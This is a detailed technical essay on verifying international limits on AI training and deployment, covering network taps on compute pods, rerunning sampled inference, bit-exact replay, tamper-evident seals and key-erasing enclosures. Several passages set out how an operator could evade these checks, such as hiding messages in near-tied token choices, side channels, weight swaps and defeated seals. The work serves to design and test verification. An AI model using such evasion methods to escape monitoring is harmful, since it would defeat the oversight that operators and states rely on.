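Yonadav Shavit proposed logs of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on enforcing rules about large training runs. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Software in each AI chip would occasionally hash the weights in the chip's memory and store the result. Inspectors would later read the logs from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and identify the declared training run that created them, in enough detail for inspectors to check.

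If an operator had trained a model in secret, its logs would contain hashes it could not explain. Under a halt on training, the check would be simpler, because every hash should match a declared model. But if the operator swapped the weights and restored them between two snapshots, the logs would not show it. The logs also depend on the chip's own software, which the operator might alter. Inspectors must also know where the chips are, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain for AI chips.

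Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed that operators declare their workloads, meaning the jobs their chips have run, so that verifiers can check them. Declarations can be true but incomplete, so the proposal also uses counters to measure the total computing that the declared jobs should add up to. If the counters for a group of chips recorded 1,000 units of computing in a month and the declared jobs accounted for only 850, the operator would have to explain the other 150. This is material accountancy applied to computing instead of plutonium, and it has a similar weakness, since the verifier must decide whether a small difference is an estimation error or a hidden job.

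### Recording traffic at the boundary

Cankaya proposes recording the traffic on the cables, so that the two states don't need chips they both trust. The design puts a boundary around a pod of accelerators. All data entering or leaving the pod must cross a link with a network tap, which copies traffic without interrupting it. Such taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

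The recording runs all the time:

1. A customer's question enters the pod and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap sees both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and maintenance traffic.
2. The tap collects the data packets into groups and hashes the contents of each group without interpreting them.
3. It sends the hashes out over an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light so that both parties receive the same hashes, and each party stores them and notes when they arrived.
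4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists the job that each run of hashes belongs to.

The verifier receives only hashes, so it does not see the questions, answers or weights. But the operator can no longer substitute other traffic, because it would not match the hashes.

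The operator might still worry that the verifier's tap was sending out secrets hidden in the timing or colour of its light pulses. Cankaya proposes that the operator's equipment receive each signal and resend it as new light, in batches or at randomised times. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can check that the operator has not changed the hashes. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry hidden data.

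*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a tap for this purpose. Each party uses a processor it trusts to check the hashes, so neither has to rely on the other's chip. The design includes an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of network packets. According to Cankaya, the most advanced active warden so far was a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has made one with fixed circuits, which would be harder to attack.

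### Rerunning a sample of the records

The verifier checks the records later, in an isolated facility inside the operator's data centre. It might be as small as three racks of servers. A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the recorded traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details of the original run.
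3. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and reconstruct the question and answer.
4. Each computer has the declared job run again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each then checks that the job complied with the agreement, including whether the model was on the permitted list.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. The facility releases a result only if they agree, and normally the result contains little more than the hashes it checked.

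The trusted computers can be small and simple because ordinary AI accelerators do the heavy calculation. The trusted computers send the accelerators the question without the recorded answer, so a compromised accelerator cannot pass the check by copying that answer.

Arms control has a precedent for this kind of facility. CIVET, a system that Cankaya cites, analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. Inspectors receive only a yes-or-no result, which keeps the warhead's design secret.

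### How a swap would come to light

Suppose an operator runs an undeclared model on Wednesday and restores the declared weights on Thursday. By then the verifier has Wednesday's hashes. A month later it picks one of them, and the operator has to explain the traffic behind it. If the operator admits which model it used, the verifier will see that the model is not on the permitted list. If the operator claims that the declared model produced the answer, rerunning that model will probably give a different answer. If the operator alters the traffic before supplying it, the traffic will not match the hash.

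The check tests the weights by their output, without reading the accelerator's memory. The weights, the question and a few recorded settings determine the answer, so if a rerun with the baseline weights reproduces the answer, that is evidence that the pod used those weights at that moment. The rerun also detects changes that a hash of the weights would miss, such as a small add-on in spare memory or a different system prompt, if they affected the answer.

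Because the records persist, a verifier can examine many moments of the same day. In the earlier example, memory checks at random times, averaging one a day, had a 4% chance of catching a one-hour swap. With 50 records from random times in that day, the chance is

1 − (23/24)⁵⁰ ≈ 88%,

if traffic is steady and every record from the undeclared model fails its rerun. The verifier can also return to a suspicious day and pick more.

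### Side channels and hidden sites

The taps record only data that crosses the boundary. An operator could train a second model in a pod's spare memory without the taps recording the calculation. But the operator would usually have to bring in data and send out results, and explain both as part of a declared job. Cankaya would add memory challenges and compare the pod's output with what its hardware should have been able to produce.

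The operator could also use side channels, which carry data outside the monitored cable. Radio signals and power lines offer the most capacity. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold them below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. But text from a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens takes only about 17 bits per token, so the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The limit would therefore protect against smuggling weights out, but not against someone using a hidden model through the channel.

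An undeclared data centre would have no taps. Cankaya's design assumes that the verifier already knows where the relevant chips are, so the verifier would need some other way to track them.

Nobody has built the whole system. One open question is how much of a pod's outgoing traffic an operator could explain from its incoming traffic, since ordinary network software can split the same data into packets differently on each run. Monitoring permitted training would be harder, because the boundary might have to surround a whole cluster, or the taps would have to record the very fast links between accelerators.

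### Why honest reruns can differ

Rerunning a job is useful only if an honest operator's answer can be reproduced. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. An accelerator adds up thousands of products at a time, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of conversations it is processing together.

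A language model chooses one token at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, even these tiny rounding differences can change the choice. Everything after that point may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same question on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

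A verifier can either measure whether a difference is small enough to be innocent or record enough detail to reproduce the rounding exactly.

### Measuring the difference

Karvonen and colleagues measure it. To produce varied text, the software normally adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number from which anyone can generate the same noise again. A verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the declared model should have picked, and then calculate the gap

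δ = max_i (ℓ_i + T·g_i) − (ℓ_s + T·g_s)

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how much the noise matters) and s is the token the operator sent. If the verifier's totals were 7.31 for "blue" and 7.30 for "grey", an operator who sent "grey" would have a gap of 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. A token with a total of 4.1 would have a gap of 3.21, which would be much harder to explain by rounding.

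The verifier feeds in the whole recorded conversation and obtains the scores for every position at once, which typically allows three to five times the throughput of generating the answer again token by token. The operator must fix the seed in advance, or it could try many seeds until one produced the answer it wanted.

The team tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on NVIDIA A100 and H200 GPUs, with about a million tokens per setup. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The test could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the false-positive rate held to 1%. Lower precision in the model's working memory was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

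Differences between honest setups weakened the test. With a mixture of GPU types, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One honest setup of that model, running on different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as the version with less precise working memory did. The team left this honest setup out of the main results. An agreement would have to settle such cases beforehand by listing the software that operators may use.

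A second version of the test compares compressed records of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But those records do not prove which model generated the text. An operator could generate an answer with a hidden model, then pass it through the declared model and record the resulting numbers. Those records would match perfectly. The seed test would detect this, because the declared model would not have produced those tokens.

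Neither version was tested on retrained weights, the case that matters most here. Training that changes a model's answers broadly would presumably be at least as easy to detect as rounding to 4 bits. Training that targets only replies to a rare phrase could leave almost every other answer the same, and a random sample might never include the phrase.

### Messages hidden in the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach against a thief who controls an AI company's server and sends out the weights a few bits at a time by choosing between plausible words in the model's output. An operator under an agreement could get a hidden model's results past the network taps in the same way.

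A verifier can limit how much information such a message carries. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens at some position, the choice between them can convey 1 bit. If only 2% of positions allow such a choice, the average is about 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits if any token in a vocabulary of 130,000 could pass.

The team tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. In the team's example, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is less clear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in the introduction.

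Rinberg and colleagues assume a trustworthy log of every question, answer and seed, a random selection that the attacker cannot predict, and no side channels. A company can arrange the log and the random selection for itself. Between rival states, network taps would have to supply the log, and side channels would remain a problem.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from incomplete records. In tests with two common serving programs, repeated runs gave identical results when five things stayed the same:

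- the model of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the number format that the operator used
- the division of the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly while a service runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results, but a major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%.

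True randomness appeared only in some models with weights stored as small integers. It came from a type of instruction that lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. An agreement could require operators to use existing alternatives to such instructions.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on checking the numerical codes that search systems compute from text, found the same pattern in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them slightly. Recording the batch size is usually enough to reproduce a result. With one 8-bit format, however, results also changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, so an operator would have to keep the whole batch.

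Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier would not need the operator's type of chip. For the feed-forward block of Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program matched every intermediate value on four NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values tested with a 4,000-token input. The program does not yet cover models that send each token to only a few of many "expert" parts, as most frontier models do, and Cankaya did not test training or other makers' chips.

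Exact replay allows a far more sensitive test of weights than comparing words. The operator can hash the internal numbers at the last layer and last token of a long conversation. Because that hash depends on the calculations leading up to it, almost any change to the weights involved should alter it, even if the words stay the same. The test would miss changes to weights the conversation doesn't use, such as those in an expert it never reaches.

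The rounding can also reveal hidden work. If an operator added an undeclared conversation to a batch of 64, the batch size would be 65, and the rounding would often differ. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference to the rounding when the models were reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra conversation could have gone unnoticed.

The amount of computing needed looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 50 batches a day, each with 64 conversations of 6,000 tokens, would take about three large server processors, and at least ten times as many if the program has to reproduce the rounding. The estimate is for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If 0.1% of the records were false and these were scattered, checking 3,200 conversations would give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the 64 conversations in a batch run at the same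 time, so for detecting a swap the sample size is closer to 50, as in the one-hour example.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, might one day replace the isolated facility, but they are still slow. One system that Cankaya cites needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model of 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Such proofs also do not yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

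### False alarms

Without exact replay, even honest answers often differ from their reruns. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared honest answers from four models with reruns. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41.2% to 87.2% of answers contained at least one mismatch. When the team applied Rinberg and colleagues' rule so that a single "dangerous" token raised an alarm, 98% to 100% of honest series of 250 answers triggered it.

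Their alternative keeps a running score for each series. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Take q = 0.2 and λ = 2.5. A suspicious answer triples the score and any other answer halves it. If the operator is honest, the average multiplier is at most

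0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise. Five suspicious answers in a row would take it to 243. A score like this has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores and allows another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%.

In the experiments, the method raised no false alarms and caught every series in which the attacker did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed, as an operator under inspection would, could hide changes among near-ties, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B the method caught none of these series within 250 answers. The 1% limit holds only if the questions, model and software remain similar to those used to estimate q, so a routine software update could require a new estimate.

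### Deciding what a mismatch means

Exact replay should make mismatches rare, but it cannot show what caused them. Cankaya's examples of possible causes are an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and a mistake in the checking software. The threat of detection deters operators much less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if verifiers treat every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

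The two sides therefore need to test the system beforehand to learn which errors it commonly produces, and agree on a procedure that requires the operator to disclose more at each stage until they can identify the cause. Cankaya does not specify the procedure. A sensible one would probably begin with more reruns, because different causes should produce different patterns.

| What further reruns show | Likely cause | Possible next step |
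|---|---|---|
| The trusted computers disagree with one another | Fault or tampering in the isolated facility | Repeat on replacement machines |
| The answer matches a different batch size or permitted software version | Error in the operator's records | Correct the manifest and check more of it |
| One record fails, but its neighbours match | Brief hardware fault, or one altered answer | Record it and watch the rate |
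| Records from one accelerator keep failing | Faulty chip | Remove the chip and test it on known inputs |
| Every record from a pod fails for several hours, then they match again | Changed model, or an unrecorded software change | Require an explanation, then inspect the pod |

The third pattern is the hardest to judge, because an operator could alter individual answers and blame the hardware. The parties could set a limit on unexplained failures, based on the rate seen in trials. If hardware faults corrupted one record in 100,000 (an invented rate), a verifier rerunning 3,200 records a day would expect about one failure a month. Ten in a month would need investigation, even if each looked like a hardware fault.

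They also need a limit on faults in the verifier's equipment. If the verifier rigged its computer to disagree, the facility would release no result, and the missing result could pass one bit of secret information to the verifier. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such faults to allow and investigating if there are more.

Under Cankaya's design, an operator who cannot produce the traffic behind a hash fails the challenge outright. This is stricter than the IAEA's practice with an inconclusive camera record, where inspectors first look for other evidence from the same period. The stricter rule seems fair for the text of questions and answers, because the operator could keep several copies. At 1 TB a day, the volume in one example from Rinberg and colleagues, a year of text would take up 365 TB. If a failed disk were an acceptable excuse, an operator could destroy the records of any day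 it did not want to explain.

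## Physical seals and enclosures for computers

An operator who can open a device may be able to falsify the hashes or traffic logs it reports, so a verifier might want to seal it, as the IAEA seals its own cameras. New Jersey tried to protect the computers in its voting machines with seals and failed badly.

### New Jersey's voting machines

Most of the state's counties used the AVC Advantage, a voting machine that recorded votes electronically, with no paper record. Three chips on a circuit board held the program that counted the votes, and replacing one of them was enough to make the machine alter its results in that election and later ones. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes six successive seal schemes, which Appel studied as an expert witness in a lawsuit over the machines.

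| Date | What the state did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2008 | Sealed the cartridge that held the results, but not the cover over the chips | Poll workers recorded the seal's number about half the time |
| November 2008 | Added three kinds of seal to protect the cover | Appel found ways to defeat them all |
| December 2008 | Proposed four new kinds of seal | Appel removed and replaced them all in court in under 45 minutes |
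| March 2009 | Proposed six kinds of seal in nine places | Roger Johnston, who had led the Los Alamos tests, defeated them all in court |
| August 2009 | Chose new seals, according to a supplier's press release | It is unclear whether this scheme ever existed |
| 2010 | Came under a court order to write rules for using seals | The state missed the July deadline and had still not chosen its seals in September |

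The inspections were as weak as the seals. Poll workers had entered a seal number on only half of a sample of 50 results forms from the February 2008 primary. That November, Appel and his observers watched five polling places close, and in two of them the workers left the seals on the floor. Poll workers had no list of the numbers that should have been on each machine, so they could not have noticed a substituted seal. No county refused to certify a result over missing seal numbers.

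Close inspection did not always reveal tampering. Appel handed the judge two padlock-shaped seals, one of which he had tampered with, and she said, "For the record, I can't see any difference." Adding more seals caused other problems. The state's elections director ruined nine adhesive seals in a row before he found one he could use. Johnston testified that he had seen at most three seals on high-security applications such as nuclear safeguards, and that inspectors cannot pay much attention to any one seal when there are many.

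Routine maintenance also undermined the seals. The cover protected the batteries as well as the program chips, and the batteries needed replacing every year or two. Whoever replaced them had to remove the seals and could have changed the chips at the same time.

Appel concludes that seals can work on a container designed for them, for a limited time, against people with limited access, if the inspectors have good reason to report problems. AI data centres would meet few of these conditions, since operators have access to their machines every day for years. A verifier's inspectors would at least have a reason to report what they found, unlike in New Jersey, where the officials responsible for the voting machines also checked the seals.

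### Changes that leave every seal intact

Even perfect seals would not have made the voting machines secure. Appel cites two attacks that other researchers demonstrated without touching a seal. One used an altered front panel, which lay outside the sealed compartment. The other took control of the machine through a cartridge port that no seal covered.

An AI server has many more such openings. Operators use its data connections to load models, install updates and exchange text with customers, so a verifier cannot seal the ports shut without ending the service.

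| Change | How the operator makes it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an accelerator or its memory | By opening the case | A seal |
| Altering the circuit that signs hashes | By opening the case | A seal |
| Loading different weights | Over a data connection | A hash taken while they are in memory, or a rerun of recorded answers |
| Adding a small set of extra weights | Over a data connection | A memory challenge, or a rerun |
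| Installing altered firmware | Over a data connection | Attestation of the firmware |

A seal on the case can help show that the device reporting on the weights is still the one the verifier approved, but it cannot show that the weights stayed the same. The circuits and counters that record changes to memory need the protection of a seal because their designers mostly assumed that nobody would attack the hardware physically.

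### Erasing a key on entry

A hardware security module is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them inside a protective enclosure. If someone breaches the enclosure, the module erases its keys. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a device can detect entry. A fine conductor runs through the walls, and a circuit keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or disturbs the conductor. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the mains power is off, and if the battery fails too, the module responds as if someone had broken in.

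Johnston applied a similar principle to seals. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair or replace the seal. Johnston's "anti-evidence" seal holds proof that nobody has entered, and destroys that proof when it detects entry. *Tamper-Evident Seals* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the seal gives the correct passcode only if nobody has tampered with it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* names four such devices, including one for cargo trucks.

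In a simple version, the inspector and the seal might share a secret number s, and every hour the seal would display a four-digit code computed from the hash h(s ‖ t), where t is the time. An inspector who arrives at 3 p.m. on Tuesday can calculate the correct code. Opening the container destroys s, so an intruder would have to guess the code, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A perfect copy of the seal's casing would not help, because it would not contain s.

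A computer can use a digital signature instead of a passcode:

1. When the verifier installs the device, the device creates a pair of keys inside its enclosure. The verifier records the public key, and the private key never leaves.
2. At each check, the device signs the verifier's nonce together with the hash of the weights W: σ = Sign(nonce ‖ h(W)).
3. If someone breaches the enclosure, the device erases the private key.
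4. An operator who has opened the enclosure can no longer produce a valid σ, however neatly it has repaired the case.

The verifier learns from a valid signature what is in memory now. The key's survival is also evidence that nobody has opened the enclosure since installation, just as an intact seal would be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this link between key and enclosure for AI chips, so that tampering would wipe the private key that a chip uses to sign claims about its work.

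Once the private key is gone, forging a signature is harder than repairing a broken seal so that it looks intact. A repaired seal only has to fool one inspector on one day, and an operator can practise on spare seals beforehand. Software rejects any invalid signature, however close it is to a valid one. With a typical modern key, forging a signature without the private key would take around 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, operations.

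Operators would therefore look for other ways to cheat. They might get past the sensors unnoticed or obtain a copy of the key, perhaps from the factory. The chance of a false assurance is roughly

P(undetected entry) + P(copied key).

If each of these were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 500, and a longer key would not improve it.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can avoid the need for a battery. The device derives its key from tiny irregularities in its own materials, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, rather than storing one. Damaging the wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer derive the right key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out two drawbacks. Deriving the key may take seconds, which could be too slow against some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds.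 Each time, the device also has to hold the key briefly in ordinary circuits, where an attacker with the right instruments might read it.

Key erasure can also cause false alarms. A flat battery erases the key just as a break-in does, and the verifier may not be able to tell which happened. If 0.5% of devices failed this way each year (an invented rate), a verifier with 100,000 devices would have to investigate 500 cases a year.

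### FlexHEG enclosures

Petrie and colleagues want to protect AI accelerators in this way. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would enclose each accelerator with its memory and a small secure processor. All data going in or out would pass through that processor, which could check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and sign statements about it. The parties to an agreement would have to approve rule changes jointly. The processor would need safe storage for its keys, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply.

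FlexHEG's designers also consider permanently disabling the accelerator after a breach, by blowing many microscopic fuses, sending a surge of voltage through the chip or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Erasing the key seems enough for checking weights, because the verifier mainly needs to know that a breach has occurred. Destroying the chip would stop the operator from using it outside the rules, but every false alarm would also destroy an accelerator. Saboteurs who could trigger the mechanism remotely could destroy a whole data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore separates the tamper response from the processor that communicates with the outside world.

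*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal. The verifier would investigate any accelerator that missed one, much as the IAEA follows up missing health reports from its cameras.

Experts have become less confident in these enclosures. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best ones. The 2025 report says a state probably could, though it could not estimate the cost per device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software, and that existing ones may not be good enough for high-stakes international use.

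The effort needed per device matters because a large hidden project needs many accelerators. If a skilled team needs three days to defeat one enclosure, it would need 3,000 days to free 1,000 accelerators enclosed individually, but only 42 days if they were enclosed in racks of 72. A state could hire more teams, but each enclosure they opened would be another chance to make a mistake.

### Heat and repairs

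The devices that IBM and a company called Private Machines sell with the highest United States government rating for physical security are cryptographic processors, which give off far less heat than AI accelerators. *Technical Options* puts the heat from one NVIDIA B200 at up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure without openings would have to conduct that heat through its wall. The temperature difference across the wall is

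ΔT = PL ÷ (kA),

where P is the power, L the thickness, k the conductivity of the material and A the area. Petrie and colleagues work this out for 2 cm of copper over a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres:

(700 × 0.02) ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C.

At 1,200 watts, a chip of the same size would be about 73 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. A thinner wall would conduct heat better but leave less room for sensors.

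The alternative is to cool the computers by letting air or liquid through holes in the enclosure. For air cooling, designers could fill the holes with metallised foam, which lets air in but stops instruments from passing straight through, and use radio waves to check that nobody has changed its shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

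Repairs are probably a bigger obstacle. Accelerators fail often, and the more of them an enclosure holds, the sooner somebody has to open it. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year (an invented rate), an enclosure holding n of them has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of at least one failure that year.

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
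| 8 | 34% |
| 72 | 97.5% |

With one accelerator per enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit without opening it. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators would need about 500 replacements a year. Each time, the verifier would have to remove the old public key from its list, examine the new unit and record its key. Without these checks, replacements would give the operator the same opportunity that battery changes gave insiders in New Jersey.

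A larger enclosure could include spare accelerators. If failures were independent, a rack built with 80 accelerators would have about a 98% chance of keeping 72 working for a year. Over two years, however, nearly eight would be expected to fail, which would use up the spares. *Technical Options* notes that spares work better in systems where accelerators connect through central switches than in grids such as Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

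### A module that only runs models

In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a more specialised device called a secure weight module. It is an accelerator that can run a model but cannot train one, housed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no general-purpose instructions. Its memory would consist of a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs, with only fixed connections between them. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything other than a valid operation.

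The agenda mainly aims to prevent weight theft, although it also mentions international verification. The write-once store might be the most useful part for verifying a halt on training, because an operator who cannot overwrite the weights cannot swap them out and later restore the originals. If the module could also take weights only from that store, it could not run a model hidden in spare memory. Designers would have to check this carefully, because language models also multiply intermediate values by one another, so an operator might try to disguise a second model's weights as input.

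The verifier would have to watch the operator load the weights, and would also have to check their hash and record the module's public key. Otherwise the operator could load a different model into a second module and swap it for the first. A permitted update to the model might require new hardware, or a method, controlled jointly by the two sides, for clearing the store.

Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. They estimate that the complete module is several years from production. They also cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance able to withstand a well-resourced state would take 18 months to four years to develop. FIPS 140-3, the United States standard used to rate the IBM and Private Machines devices, was not explicitly designed for such attackers.

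| Technology | What exists |
|---|---|
| Hardware security modules | On sale. No public report of anyone breaking the current top-rated devices by 2025, but someone had broken an older IBM model |
| Anti-evidence seals | Four designs from Los Alamos |
| FlexHEG | A prototype project using ordinary parts, for under $5,000 a unit, which does not aim to meet all the security requirements |
| Enclosures that sense intrusion by radio | A prototype, tested only with metal probes |
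| Secure weight module | A proposal |

Nobody appears to have put a high-end AI accelerator in an enclosure that has withstood a serious attack. Testing has been limited. For example, the radio prototype was tested with metal probes, but an intruder might use a probe made of another material.

### Guards, cameras and random inspections

FlexHEG's designers hope that secure hardware can replace a trusted third party. Cankaya thinks full assurance against a highly capable attacker is unlikely in the near future and may never come. Cankaya would still use seals and PUFs, but only as one layer of defence, with cameras, sensors or vetted guards watching the equipment while it is in use.

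Some of this monitoring would be continuous. The verifier would track who enters the data centre and which devices they handle, and would watch the outer perimeter and the cabling of its own equipment. Its sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds but transmit only an alarm, so that they could not leak the operator's secrets. Inspectors would check other things, including seals and the origin of devices, by random sampling. To keep inspectors from stealing secrets, the operator might require them to work in teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

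Random inspection can make up for fairly poor seals. Suppose that an operator has tampered with 1% of its enclosures and that an inspector recognises tampering only half the time. Each random inspection then has a 0.5% chance of finding a case, and 600 inspections give

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An operator can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, as Cankaya acknowledges, and might reduce the inspectors' success rate to well below half. But the operator would still have to get past the guards, cameras and seals on every attempt. An intruder who disabled one of the verifier's devices would also have to forge plausible signed reports from it, or the verifier would notice that the reports had stopped.

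Cankaya's approach seems better for an agreement that has to start soon, because it does not require new accelerators. Key-erasing enclosures could still be useful on the verifier's own equipment. A network tap is small and should give off little heat, so it would fit in an ordinary tamper-responding case far more easily than an accelerator would. The verifier could build the whole device itself, and inspectors could replace a failed one without touching the machines that hold the weights. The operator would want to know what was inside a box it was not allowed to open, so the verifier could deliver several identical boxes and let the operator choose one at random to take apart.
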